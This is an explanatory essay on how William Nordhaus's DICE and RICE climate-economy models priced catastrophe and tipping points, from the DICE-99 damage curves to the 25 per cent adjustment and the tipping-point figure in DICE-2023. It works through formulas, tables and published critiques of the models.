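Nordhaus and Boyer's original catastrophe curve is a straight line up to 3 °C of warming and a power function of temperature above that. It implies a cost of about 0.41 per cent of output at 1 °C and 1.22 per cent at 3 °C.

This curve does not appear in the model. The quadratic for each region passes through zero and through the region's total damage, including catastrophe, at 2.5 and 6 °C, so it uses neither the straight line nor the power function. The National Academies' *Damages Module*, a chapter of their review of the models, notes that the totals come from the last fully documented regional and sectoral estimates for DICE and RICE.

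Fitting a quadratic leaves the value placed on catastrophe unchanged at 2.5 and 6 °C but changes it at other temperatures. Quadratics fitted at the same temperatures add together, so the catastrophe part can be separated from total damage. It is −0.127T + 0.214T² per cent of output, where T is warming in °C. At 1 °C this gives 0.09 per cent instead of 0.41.

The quadratic also changes the slope, which matters more for policy than the level because the social cost of carbon depends on how much extra damage a little more warming causes. At 2.5 °C, the price of catastrophe rises by 0.41 percentage points per degree on the original straight line and by 0.94 points on the quadratic. Replacing the line with the quadratic therefore more than doubles catastrophe's contribution to marginal damage at that temperature.

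DICE-99 needed one equation for the whole world, and Nordhaus and Boyer did not get it by averaging the regional ones. They first adjusted population, productivity and emissions so that DICE-99 matched RICE-99 when governments do nothing. Then they set the coefficients for damage and for the cost of cutting emissions so that the two models recommended nearly the same carbon taxes and emissions cuts. The result, from the computer code in their book, is:

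D = −0.0045T + 0.0035T²

D is damage as a fraction of the output that remains after damage, so warming destroys a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + D) of output (Ω in the notation used earlier). At 2.5 °C, D is −0.01125 + 0.02188, or 1.06 per cent. At 6 °C, D is −0.027 + 0.126, or 9.9 per cent, so warming destroys 9.0 per cent of output.

The next table compares this with the average of the eight regional equations in the RICE-99 code, weighted here by 1995 output. All figures are percentages of output.

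| Warming | Catastrophe, original curve | Catastrophe, quadratic | All damage, RICE-99 equations | All damage, DICE-99 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 2 °C | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 °C | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| 3 °C | 1.22 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| 4 °C | 2.52 | 2.92 | 4.12 | 3.80 |
| 6 °C | 6.94 | 6.94 | 9.82 | 9.90 |

The RICE-99 equations give slightly less than the published 1.50 per cent at 2.5 °C, partly because the weights differ and partly because the printed coefficients do not reproduce the regional totals exactly. The gap between the last two columns is much larger at 2.5 °C, where DICE-99 gives about 30 per cent less damage than the published regional average, but the two models agree closely at 6 °C. Below about 1.3 °C, the DICE-99 equation gives a small gain from warming, although the price of catastrophe in the original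 estimates is positive at any warming above zero.

The likely explanation is that Nordhaus and Boyer matched the models on carbon taxes, which depend on the steepness of the damage curve and hardly at all on its height. At 2.5 °C, damage rises by 1.30 percentage points per degree in DICE-99 and by 1.33 in the averaged RICE-99 equations. The carbon taxes differ by only 3.5 per cent on average over the first 12 decades.

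Nothing required the two models to agree on total damage, and they don't. To measure the total cost of warming, Nordhaus and Boyer ran both models with damage set to zero, as if some free technology had cancelled all the effects of climate change. Removing the damage was worth $3.9 trillion in RICE-99 and $2.8 trillion in DICE-99, which is 29 per cent less. DICE-99 therefore approximates RICE-99 well for choosing a carbon tax but poorly for estimating what climate change costs.

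In the averaged RICE-99 equations, catastrophe accounts for about 70 per cent of the extra damage per degree, both at 2.5 °C and at 4 °C. This is a better measure of its share in DICE-99 than its share of total damage, because Nordhaus and Boyer preserved the steepness of the damage curve when they tuned the model. Dividing 1.02 by 1.06 gives a misleading 96 per cent, since the tuning reduced the total without specifying which category shrank. RICE-99 gives an optimal carbon tax for 2005 of $9.13 per tonne of carbon, in 1990 dollars. Without catastrophe, the tax would probably be around $3.

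### A lasting collapse as a yearly charge

The 1994 survey asked about a permanent loss of income, but the yearly damage that represents it in DICE-99 shrinks whenever the temperature falls. If warming reached 3 °C and people later brought it down to 1.5 °C by removing carbon dioxide from the air, damage in DICE-99 would fall from 1.8 to 0.1 per cent of output. But if the monsoon had failed at 3 °C, cooling might not restore it, in which case India would still be poor.

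Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2013), in *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change*, criticize the same feature in DICE-2007. They describe two damage curves, one for before a tipping point and a higher one for after it. The world can move up and down either curve as the temperature changes, but it can't return from the higher curve to the lower one. DICE has only one curve, so high temperatures today reduce output today but have no direct effect on damage in later years.

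One good reason to accept this simplification is practical. Nordhaus and Boyer wanted a model that students could run in a spreadsheet, and a model without random events has only one future to calculate. If a collapse could come in any year, the program would need one best plan for the world before the collapse and another for the world after it, for every possible date. This was a serious obstacle at the time. According to Cai and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency still thought in 2010 that combining long-run models with standard macroeconomic models that include random shocks was beyond the scientific frontier.

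DICE-99 replaces the risk of catastrophe with a certain yearly loss, which is nearly correct for small risks. Nordhaus and Boyer set that loss so that people with the risk aversion they assume would be about as well off bearing it every year as living with the risk. This leaves out a smaller effect, because a catastrophe would make other losses hurt more. With risk aversion of 4, a loss of 1 per cent of income hurts about 2.9 times as much in a world that has already lost 30 per cent (0.7 to the power of −3). At a 1.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, this makes gradual damage about 2 per cent worse on average, which is negligible beside the other uncertainties. At the 6.8 per cent chance that Nordhaus and Boyer assume for 6 °C of warming, it makes gradual damage about 13 per cent worse.

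The simplification fails when timing matters. In DICE-99, a year at 2.5 °C costs the same whether the temperature stays there for ten years or a century, although a longer stay would give a catastrophe more opportunities to happen. A late return to lower temperatures removes the risk entirely. Both features make waiting look cheaper than it would be if the harm were permanent. Nordhaus and Boyer found that postponing the best policy by ten years reduced its net benefit in RICE-99 from $198 billion to $192 billion, and called the loss trivially small. Much of that result comes from the slow response of temperature to emissions, but a damage function without lasting harm also contributes. For this reason, models that keep the event random can produce a high optimal carbon price from the start.

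Extra carbon can make a catastrophe both more likely and worse. A VoxEU column on tipping points distinguishes these effects and argues that most integrated assessment models omit both. DICE-99 roughly accounts for the higher likelihood, because the value it places on catastrophic risk rises with temperature as the assumed probability goes from 1.2 to 6.8 per cent. It omits the greater severity, because it assumes a loss of 30 per cent of world income at every temperature.

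Finally, DICE-99 does not let policymakers learn as the climate changes. A real government would watch the ocean currents and ice sheets, and might cut emissions sharply if they began to change. It might also regret having waited if the warning came too late. Nordhaus and Boyer list learning among the unfinished parts of their work, and accept that risk aversion and the chance to learn could change how strict climate policy should be and when it should start.

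## What happened to the catastrophe figure between DICE-2007 and DICE-2016?

Nordhaus kept a separate estimate of catastrophic loss in DICE-2007 but dropped it in DICE-2013R. Instead, he took total damage from published studies and added 25 per cent to cover catastrophe and everything else the studies leave out. The total loss at 3 °C of warming still stayed between 1.8 and 2.5 per cent of output from DICE-99 to the last revision of DICE-2016. But the amount Nordhaus set aside for catastrophe shrank from about two-thirds of the loss to an unstated part of the 25 per cent addition, which makes up one-fifth of the total.

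The table shows the loss as a percentage of what the economy would have produced without warming. T is warming in °C. The figures for DICE-99 come from the code in Nordhaus and Boyer's book, and the figures for later versions come from coefficients that Keen and colleagues collected.

| Version | Fraction of output lost | 2.5 °C | 3 °C | 6 °C | How catastrophe enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-99 | D/(1 + D), with D = −0.0045T + 0.0035T² | 1.05 | 1.77 | 9.0 | Separate estimate |
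| DICE-2007 | D/(1 + D), with D = 0.0028388T² | 1.74 | 2.49 | 9.3 | Separate estimate |
| DICE-2010 | Depends on temperature and sea level | – | – | – | Inside the total |
| DICE-2013R | D/(1 + D), with D = 0.00267T² | 1.64 | 2.35 | 8.8 | Part of the 25 per cent |
| DICE-2016R | 0.00236T² | 1.48 | 2.12 | 8.5 | Part of the 25 per cent |
| DICE-2016R2 | 0.00227T² | 1.42 | 2.04 | 8.2 | Part of the 25 per cent |

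Nordhaus's results for the last version, 2.1 per cent at 3 °C and 7.9 per cent at 6 °C, differ slightly from those his coefficient gives.

DICE-2007 raised the loss at every temperature up to about 6.8 °C, and the later revisions in the table lowered it. Keen and colleagues conclude from their list that every revision since DICE-99 has lowered the damage. Their mistake seems to come from a sign error, because they give the first coefficient of DICE-99 as plus 0.0045, while the code has minus 0.0045. With the plus sign, the loss at 3 °C is 4.3 per cent instead of 1.8.

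### DICE-2007

Nordhaus published DICE-2007 in *A Question of Balance* (2008) and put the details of the damage estimate in separate notes. *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty* (Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno, 2010) reports that, in these notes, catastrophe costs 1.2 per cent of world output at 2.5 °C and 4.7 per cent at 6 °C, out of total damages of 1.77 and 8.23 per cent. Catastrophe therefore makes up 68 per cent of damages at 2.5 °C, the same share as in the regional estimates of 2000, and 57 per cent at 6 °C.

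The catastrophe figure was about a sixth higher than in DICE-99 at 2.5 °C and about a third lower at 6 °C. The rise may reflect only a change in arithmetic, because Nordhaus and Boyer's inputs imply about 1.22 per cent at 2.5 °C without their apparent scaling down from 3 °C. The fall at 6 °C is harder to explain, since even the exact formula for willingness to pay would give at least 6.0 per cent.

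Ackerman and colleagues call the new figures expected values, but they were probably using the term loosely for what is still willingness to pay. If the figures were strictly expected values and the loss were still 30 per cent of income, the probability of catastrophe would be 4 per cent at 2.5 °C and about 16 per cent at 6 °C, compared with 1.2 and 6.8 per cent in DICE-99.

Ackerman and colleagues complained that Nordhaus "barely explained" his total of 8.23 per cent for damage at 6 °C, and that the model did not appear to use it. The damage equation in DICE-2007 has one coefficient, which Nordhaus chose to match the damage at 2.5 °C. On the same measure as the 8.23 per cent, the equation gives 10.2 per cent at 6 °C. A curve through both of his totals would rise with temperature to the power of 1.76, but the model uses the square, so its damage rises more steeply than his own estimates.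 The only explanation Ackerman and colleagues found for the square was a brief mention of an elasticity calculation that Nordhaus did not specify.

The estimate of catastrophe at 6 °C therefore had no influence on DICE-2007. The model used only the estimate of 1.2 per cent at 2.5 °C and scaled it with the square of temperature. At 6 °C this gives 6.9 per cent, almost exactly the DICE-99 figure that the notes had cut by a third.

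The single squared term also removed the small gain that DICE-99 showed from the first degree or so of warming. Enjoyment of warmer weather still reduces the damage at 2.5 °C, as Ackerman and colleagues point out, but it can no longer make the world total a net benefit. In the book, Nordhaus wrote that models like DICE "have limited utility in looking at the potential for catastrophic events".

### DICE-2010 and the rising sea

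For the 2010 versions, Nordhaus divided damage by physical cause. *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (Nordhaus 2011) gives the RICE-2010 damage function as the sum of three terms, one for temperature, one for sea level, and one for the concentration of carbon dioxide, which helps crops grow. He built the world curve from estimates for 12 regions and included the potential cost of catastrophe, but gave no separate amount for it.

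The origin of the regional estimates is also less clear than in 2000. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Nordhaus cited a 2009 survey of published estimates by Richard Tol and a 2007 review by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the sources for the regional functions. The National Academies later asked for better documentation of the quadratic terms for sea level and other damage, and for detail by region and sector. Without that detail, readers cannot calculate catastrophe's share of total damage, although they can for DICE-99.

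The sea-level term was a real improvement in the treatment of lasting harm. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2013), in *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis*, described how it works. The group, which brought together US government departments, was updating the official estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. In DICE-2010 the sea rises for four reasons:

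- Water expands as it warms. Each decade, sea level moves 2 per cent of the way towards a long-run rise of 0.5 metres for every degree of warming.
- Glaciers and small ice caps add 0.8 centimetres a decade for every degree.
- The Greenland ice sheet adds nothing below 1 °C. Above that, its long-run contribution grows in a straight line, reaching 7.3 metres at 3.5 °C.
- The Antarctic ice sheet gains a little ice below 3 °C. Above 3 °C it starts to lose ice, and by 6 °C it adds 2.5 centimetres a decade.

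If the world stayed at 3 °C of warming for a century, thermal expansion would raise sea level by about 27 centimetres and glaciers by 24, before counting Greenland. This version includes thresholds for Greenland and Antarctica, the closest DICE came to modelling tipping points between 2007 and 2016. But even at 6 °C, the Antarctic ice sheet adds only 25 centimetres a century, far less than would the West Antarctic collapse that Nordhaus and Boyer had listed among the possible catastrophes.

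Damage in DICE-2010 also lasts longer, because the sea keeps rising long after the world begins to cool. In DICE-99 and DICE-2007, damage falls as soon as the temperature does. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon compared damage in the baseline run of DICE-2010 with what the DICE-2007 function would have given. The new damage is 14 per cent lower in 2065, 20 per cent higher in 2300 and 160 per cent higher in 2595. For 2095, when warming reaches 3.4 °C, Nordhaus put the loss at $12 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of output, compared with 3.2 per cent under the old function. After discounting, the new function slightly lowered the social cost of carbon, even though it greatly increased damage in the distant future.

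Nordhaus warned that this version was of limited use for studying catastrophic climate change, because he had calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4 °C and its form always keeps the loss below 100 per cent of output. He still took the danger seriously. In a paper for the Collège de France from about the same time, he listed three developments that had upset an earlier, more relaxed view of climate policy. One was the shift from a picture of smooth change to one with abrupt, irreversible tipping points.

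### DICE-2013R and the 25 per cent

In the manual for the next version, DICE-2013R, Nordhaus and Sztorc dropped the separate sea-level damage and returned to a single squared term in temperature. They also stopped adding up damage category by category. Instead, they fitted a curve to the published totals in Tol's 2009 survey and increased the resulting estimates by a quarter.

*A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change* (Nordhaus and Moffat, 2017) reprints the passage on the increase, which lists what published studies generally omit: biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, political reactions, extreme events (including sea-level rise, changes in ocean circulation and accelerated climate change), catastrophic events, very long-term warming, and uncertainty about virtually everything from economic growth to damage. Nordhaus wrote that the 25 per cent increase was consistent with other studies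 but "largely a judgmental adjustment".

The published studies give a damage coefficient of about 0.00214, and the adjustment raises it to 0.00267. At 3 °C, the studies account for damage of 1.9 per cent of output, and the adjustment adds about 0.5 percentage points. The adjustment covers coral reefs, wars and errors in growth forecasts as well as catastrophe, and Nordhaus did not divide it among them.

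Nordhaus had made this kind of adjustment before. Keen and colleagues quote his first estimate, from 1991, which put the measurable damage from 3 °C of warming at 0.25 per cent of American income. He suggested raising this to about 1 per cent of world income to cover what he could not measure, and called the change "purely ad hoc". That allowance was three times the measured damage, whereas the allowance in DICE-2013R is a quarter of the damage measured for that model. The studies were more comprehensive by 2013, but that alone does not justify any particular number.

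Fitting the curve to Tol's survey caused two further problems. In Nordhaus and Moffat's tabulation, none of the survey's estimates was for more than 3 °C of warming. The 8.8 per cent loss that DICE-2013R gives at 6 °C therefore depends on the assumption that damage keeps rising with the square of temperature. The survey also contained serious errors. Nordhaus and Moffat tried to replicate its 14 estimates and judged seven wrong or impossible to reproduce. In one case, Tol reported a gain of 0.9 per cent of income where they found a loss of about 0.6 per cent.

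### Nordhaus and Moffat's review

One purpose of the 2017 review, which supplied the damage coefficient for the last revision of DICE-2016, was to correct those errors. Nordhaus and Moffat first searched the literature systematically. They read nearly 1,700 abstracts and found 24 articles that seemed to estimate worldwide effects, of which 11 gave enough information to use. The search missed many studies they already knew about, so they added those and results from three other climate-economy models. This gave them 36 usable estimates from 27 studies.

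They then gave every estimate a weight between 0 and 1 for its quality and independence. Nordhaus and Boyer's 1.50 per cent got a weight of 1, and the totals from DICE-2007 and DICE-2010 got 0.25 each. The largest loss in the collection, 17.8 per cent of income at 4 °C, came from a study of climate and happiness. They gave it a weight of 0.1 because they considered its methods poor.

The 1994 expert survey was included as two data points, each with half weight. One is probably mislabelled, because the loss of 10.4 per cent at 6 °C is described as the answer for scenario B but is the mean for the faster scenario C.

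Their preferred curve is a median regression with a squared temperature term. Median regression is less sensitive than ordinary regression to unusually high or low values. The curve gives a loss of 1.63 per cent of income at 3 °C and 6.53 per cent at 6 °C, or 2.04 and 8.16 per cent with the 25 per cent added. (The abstract has 8.06 for the last figure, but that must be a misprint, since 6.53 times 1.25 is 8.16.) Dividing 8.16 per cent by 36, the square of 6, gives 0.00227, the coefficient of DICE-2016R2.

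Using the median lowers the damage estimate, as trimming did in the 1994 survey. With the same weights, ordinary regression gives 1.92 per cent at 3 °C and 7.68 per cent at 6 °C, or 2.4 and 9.6 per cent after the adjustment. Nordhaus and Moffat report a margin of error of 2.21 percentage points around their 2.04 per cent, so their evidence does not rule out zero damage at 3 °C. They multiplied their original margin by 1.25 to get this figure, so they treat the adjustment itself as certain.

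### Why the review found no threshold

Nordhaus and Moffat also looked for signs of a sudden jump in damage. They fitted the power of temperature to the data instead of fixing it at 2. If damage stayed low up to some threshold and then soared, the best-fitting power would be high. Four versions of the test gave powers of 0.68, 1.15, 1.32 and 2.06. They concluded that the estimates are strong evidence against a sharp discontinuity, and that a quadratic curve summarizes them reasonably well.

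The second conclusion is fair. Two of the four versions include a constant, and the results in the appendix imply that, in the weighted one, the world would gain about 2 per cent of income at zero warming, which makes no sense. The weighted version without a constant has an exponent of 2.06, which makes it almost exactly quadratic.

The first conclusion is not evidence about the climate. Suppose that the true damage at each temperature is the sum of a gradual part, G, and a catastrophic part, C, and that the studies measure only G. A curve fitted to the studies will then approximate G, whatever C is. If C were zero up to 4 °C and 20 per cent of output beyond it, the studies' estimates would be the same as they are now, and so would the fitted power. Nordhaus and Moffat partly acknowledge this when they write that the impacts literature has "virtually no information" on thresholds, and they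 also warn that the estimates probably understate the true damage.

Some of the studies do include catastrophe, but they could not show a threshold either. These are the estimates from DICE, RICE and PAGE, a model developed by Chris Hope that includes a random catastrophic loss, and they carry a little over a fifth of the total weight. Nordhaus and Boyer had already turned their catastrophe into a smooth yearly cost. For PAGE, Nordhaus and Moffat took thousands of random runs, fitted a quadratic to them and used points from that quadratic as their data. The fit removed any jump in the original runs. The three points for the newer version of PAGE are losses of 0.72 per cent at 2 °C, 2.90 at 4 °C and 6.51 at 6 °C, which are exactly proportional to the square of the warming.

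Only five of the 36 estimates are for warming above 4 °C, and they carry about a tenth of the total weight. One of the five is the mislabelled survey answer, and another is an estimate for 10 °C that Nordhaus and Moffat call highly speculative. Even if the studies had covered every kind of damage, a threshold at 5 °C would have been hard to detect.

### What the 25 per cent replaced

The next table compares the whole adjustment with the separate price of catastrophe in DICE-99. The last column shows how large an adjustment covering only catastrophe would have to be to match that price.

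| Warming | Catastrophe in DICE-99 (% of output) | Whole adjustment in DICE-2016R2 (% of output) | Adjustment needed to match DICE-99 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 1.02 | 0.28 | 90 |
| 3 °C | 1.22 | 0.41 | 75 |
| 6 °C | 6.94 | 1.63 | 106 |

At 3 °C, the allowance for everything the studies omit is a third of what DICE-99 included for catastrophe alone, and at 6 °C it is less than a quarter. Adding the DICE-99 figure to the 1.63 per cent from the studies would give a loss of about 2.9 per cent at 3 °C instead of 2.04 per cent. Some of the studies already include catastrophe, so this sum would count part of it twice, but not enough to account for the difference.

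Total damage at 2.5 °C changed little, from 1.50 to 1.42 per cent of output, because estimated gradual damage rose while the allowance for omitted effects fell by more. Gradual damage was 0.48 per cent of output in the regional estimates of 2000 and 1.13 per cent in the studies in the 2017 review. Comparing only the totals would hide how much Nordhaus's estimates of the two parts changed.

As a result, catastrophe has much less effect on the price of carbon. Leaving it out of RICE-99 would have cut the optimal tax by about two-thirds. Dropping the adjustment from DICE-2016 would lower damage by a fifth at every temperature, and so cut the social cost of carbon by roughly a fifth, from $31 a tonne to about $25.

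The form of the adjustment is at least as questionable as its size, because a percentage of the other damage rises and falls with that damage. If agronomists found that warming harms farming less than they had thought, the allowance in DICE for a collapse of the Atlantic currents would shrink, even though nobody had learned anything new about the ocean. The DICE-99 figure was weakly supported, but critics could dispute its probability, loss and value for risk aversion separately, and the 25 per cent can't be corrected in a similar way.

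Nordhaus openly labels the adjustment as judgement, and a round number presented that way is less likely to mislead than his and Boyer's precise-looking 1.02 per cent. *The deadly hidden risks within the most prominent economic model*, a critical 2019 article in The Week, claims that he could have chosen 10, 50 or 100 per cent with equal justification. Those figures would put the loss at 3 °C at 1.8, 2.4 and 3.3 per cent of output. The claim is a little unfair, since Nordhaus checked his number against other models, but those models have much the same gaps.

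### The dispute over Lenton's survey

In the DICE-2013R manual, Nordhaus also defended leaving tipping points out of the damage function, writing that this "is consistent with the survey by Lenton et al. (2008)". That survey is *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues. Lenton has since sharply criticized Nordhaus's sentence, and he is the second author of the review by Keen and colleagues, which compares the manual with the survey.

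The 2008 survey covered parts of the climate system at least the size of a subcontinent that a small disturbance could switch into a different state. It listed nine that human activity might tip this century. Rising temperature alone could tip all of them except the Indian monsoon. The survey rated Arctic summer sea ice, with a threshold between 0.5 and 2 °C, and the Greenland ice sheet, between 1 and 2 °C, as the greatest threats. At least five others could surprise the world by being close to a tipping point. The survey also warned that society might be "lulled into a false sense of security by smooth projections". The survey is hard to read as support for a smooth damage function.

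Nordhaus explained his reading of the survey more fully in *The Climate Casino* (2013). He took it to show no critical tipping element with a time horizon of less than 300 years until warming reaches at least 3 °C. Greenland's ice sheet has a low threshold but takes centuries to melt, and the Amazon forest could be lost sooner but has a higher threshold. Keen and colleagues object that he misread the 300 years, because in the survey that figure is how long the change takes once it has begun, and it could begin within decades.

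Arctic sea ice does not fit his summary either, since it might change well within this century, according to the survey. Nordhaus seems to have left it out as not critical, relying partly on a separate table in which Lenton ranked eight tipping elements. In that table, Arctic sea ice was the most likely to tip by 2100 and had the smallest effect. But Lenton called the table a "straw man" example and ranked the effects only against each other, adding that most would be high on an absolute scale.

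Keen (2020), in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, had already accused Nordhaus of misrepresenting the science. The evidence shows that Nordhaus read it carelessly, but not whether any misrepresentation was deliberate. Part of Nordhaus's argument survives the criticism, because a tipping point with slow effects need not cause a sudden economic loss. The 2008 survey contained no estimates of economic loss, so he could not have used it to determine the shape of the damage function.

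But the claim fails even on his own reading. If the most important thresholds lie at 3 °C and above, DICE covers them. Warming passes 3 °C before the end of this century in the baseline run of DICE-2010, and the damage curve in DICE-2013R is as smooth at 4 or 5 °C as at 2 °C. Greenland's slow melting doesn't justify leaving out the damage, because DICE runs for several centuries and would discount later damage anyway. DICE-2010 had included that damage only three years earlier.

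Nordhaus did not withdraw the sentence, and Nordhaus and Moffat reprinted it in 2017 without comment. When The Week asked him about tipping points in 2019, he replied that a quadratic fits the available estimates better than a linear or a steeper curve. He also said that highly convex damage functions, which turn sharply upwards, were "a possibility, not near a certainty". The first reply is true, but those estimates leave out tipping points. The second is reasonable, but DICE-99 had put a price on a catastrophe with a probability of only 1.2 per cent, so a danger does not have to be nearly certain to belong in the model.

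When nobody knows where a threshold lies, the expected loss rises smoothly even though the actual loss would be sudden, so both sides make too much of the curve's smoothness. Suppose that passing some threshold would cost 10 per cent of output, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 6 °C. The expected loss then grows by 2 percentage points with each degree and reaches 4 per cent of output at 3 °C. A smooth function could include that loss, but at 3 °C it would need to be about three times as high as the one in DICE-2016.

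## Why does DICE-2023 add one per cent of output for tipping points?

DICE-2023 again includes a separate amount for large physical changes in the climate system. Barrage and Nordhaus add 1 per cent of output at 3 °C of warming for these tipping points. They took the figure from Dietz, Rising and colleagues' *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), which estimates the cost of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost and melting ice sheets. Because it is built up from physical processes, the figure is a clear improvement on Nordhaus's earlier allowances, which came from a survey about a depression of unspecified cause and from adding a round 25 per cent to other damage. But it leaves out most of what the 1999 figure covered, and DICE-2023 extends it to high temperatures in a way that the original study does not support.

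### Three parts of one curve

Barrage and Nordhaus build the loss at 3 °C from three parts. Published studies of the gradual effects of warming give 1.62 per cent of output, tipping points add 1.0, and a judgmental adjustment adds 0.5. The total is 3.12 per cent. They assume that each part grows with the square of the temperature rise, T, so dividing 3.12 per cent by 9 gives the coefficient of the whole damage function:

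Ω = 0.003467 × T²

The square also fixes the loss at every other temperature, as the table shows in percentages of output.

| Part of the loss | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4.5 °C | 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage studies | 0.72 | 1.62 | 3.65 | 6.48 |
| Tipping points | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| Judgmental adjustment | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| Total | 1.39 | 3.12 | 7.02 | 12.48 |

In their working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the curve. They had calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4 °C, which they considered wide enough because they thought their scenarios stayed within that range for the first hundred years. But their baseline, in which governments keep current policies, reaches 3.8 °C in 2100 and 5.4 °C in 2150, so it passes 4 °C soon after 2100 and enters the part of the curve with the least evidence behind it. The 2024 journal article repeats the warning and gives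 a loss for 4.5 °C instead of 6 °C.

Nearly all of the increase in damage since DICE-2016R2 comes from tipping points. Published studies contribute 1.62 per cent of output at 3 °C in DICE-2023, almost the same as before. Nordhaus and Moffat put the earlier loss at 2.04 per cent after adding a quarter for omitted damage, which means 1.63 per cent before the addition. The adjustment for omitted damage rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.5 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus, however, describe the 1.62 per cent as an increase from 1.22 per cent in DICE-2016, and the new coefficient as almost twice the old one, when it is about 1.5 times the 0.00227 of DICE-2016R2. They may have taken 1.63 per cent as the old total with the adjustment already included. That would explain both statements, since three-quarters of 1.63 is 1.22 and the new total of 3.12 is 1.9 times 1.63.

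### What the journal version changed

The damage function is the same in the April 2023 working paper and the March 2024 article, but several results differ. The article's figures are final.

| Result | Working paper | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100, current policies (°C) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Loss in 2100, current policies (% of output) | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020, current policies ($ a tonne) | 61 | 66 |
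| Social cost of carbon in 2020, welfare-maximising policy ($ a tonne) | 53 | 50 |
| Gain from the welfare-maximising policy ($ trillion) | 107 | 120 |
| Gain from staying below 2 °C ($ trillion) | 83 | 107 |

Tipping points make up 32 per cent of the damage, so they account for roughly $20 of the final $66.

The article also treats risk in a new way, through the discount rate. It adds two corrections to ρ, the rate at which the model gives less weight to later generations:

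ρ* = ρ − ½φ²σ²t + βπ

The first correction lowers the discount rate, because people who are unsure how rich they will be have a reason to save. φ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, t is the number of years ahead, and σ is the uncertainty about average economic growth, which Barrage and Nordhaus put at 1 percentage point a year. If φ is about 1, the correction lowers the rate by half a percentage point for damage a century away.

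The second correction raises the rate by much more. π is the extra return of 5 per cent a year that investors earn for bearing the risks of the whole economy. β, the "climate beta", measures how far spending on emissions cuts shares those risks. Barrage and Nordhaus set β at 0.5, which adds 2.5 percentage points. Added to a risk-free return of 2 per cent, this gives the model's near-term rate of 4.5 per cent.

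A beta of 0.5 means that emissions cuts bring larger benefits when the economy does well. This is reasonable for gradual damage, because a richer world has more to lose. For catastrophes the beta should probably be negative, because an emissions cut that prevents a collapse, like fire insurance, helps people most when they would otherwise be poorest. In DICE-99, risk aversion roughly doubled the estimated cost of catastrophe. In DICE-2023, the adjustment for risk reduces the present value of all damage, including the damage from tipping points. With a beta of zero, the near-term discount rate would be about 2 per cent, and at a constant 2 per cent the social cost of carbon is $176 instead of $66. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence for a beta of 0.5 is thin.

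In the article's results, staying below 2 °C yields about $12 trillion less than the welfare-maximising policy, which lets warming reach 2.6 °C by 2100. The difference is about 0.2 per cent of the present value of all future consumption, and half that in the working paper. If the damage function leaves out even a modest danger above 2 °C, the stricter limit would be worth its cost. The real cost would be higher, though, because both policies assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price.

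### How Dietz and colleagues built their estimate

Dietz and colleagues found 52 papers that modelled the economic effects of at least one tipping point. Most used an invented stand-in for the physical change, such as a sudden jump in the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, an arbitrary cut in world GDP or, in the study by Gjerde and colleagues, a permanent drop in welfare. DICE-99 also used a stand-in for catastrophe. Only 21 papers contained even a simplified account of the physics. Averaging their results would have meant little, because each paper covered one or a few tipping points in its own model, with its own assumptions about emissions and the discount rate.

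Dietz and colleagues built a new model, META (Model for Economic Tipping point Analysis), and rebuilt the tipping points from the literature inside it as separate modules. They copied each study's equations and parameters exactly, adding to them only where necessary, for example by giving a probability to an event that the original researchers had treated as a what-if.

The permafrost module and several others represent gradual processes. For example, a little more warming thaws a little more permafrost. The modules for the Amazon and the West Antarctic Ice Sheet use a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The hazard rate rises with temperature. The Antarctic event is sudden, but the sea then rises slowly.

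Each run of META starts from a standard projection of emissions, population and economic growth, with moderate emissions in the main case. The model calculates carbon dioxide and temperature with equations similar to those in DICE-2023, and also tracks methane, which thawing permafrost and ocean sediments release. It derives a temperature for each of the 180 countries in Dietz and colleagues' model from the global temperature. A damage function for each country, based on evidence of temperature's past effects on output, converts warming into lost income. A separate coastal model estimates losses from sea-level rise, and floods and droughts further reduce income in India. National saving rates determine how much of the remaining income people consume.

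The result depends heavily on an assumption about how long a hot year reduces a country's income. Economists disagree about whether the loss lasts only that year or sets back growth for good. META weights the two views equally, so if heat cuts income by 1 per cent in one year, the country is still 0.5 per cent poorer the next year, 0.25 per cent the year after, and so on. The losses add up to 2 per cent of one year's income.

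Dietz and colleagues estimated the social cost of carbon by running the model twice, the second time with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in 2020, and comparing welfare in the two runs. They did this 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain parameters. The average social cost of carbon was $52.03 a tonne without tipping points and $64.80 with all eight, an increase of 24.5 per cent.

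### Which tipping points matter most

The next table shows how much each tipping point changes the average social cost of carbon when it is the only one in the model. FUND is another climate-economy model, like PAGE, and DSICE is a version of DICE with random events.

| Tipping point | Model of the original study | What it changes in META | Effect on the social cost of carbon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
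| Methane hydrates in the ocean | PAGE | Methane emissions | +13.1 |
| Permafrost | PAGE | Carbon dioxide and methane emissions | +8.4 |
| West Antarctic Ice Sheet | DICE | Sea level | +2.9 |
| Greenland ice sheet | DICE | Sea level | +1.8 |
| Indian summer monsoon | RICE | Output in India | +1.3 |
| Amazon rainforest | DSICE | Carbon dioxide emissions | +0.1 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | FUND | National temperatures | −1.4 |
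| Arctic sea ice and land snow | PAGE | Heat that the earth absorbs | −1.7 |

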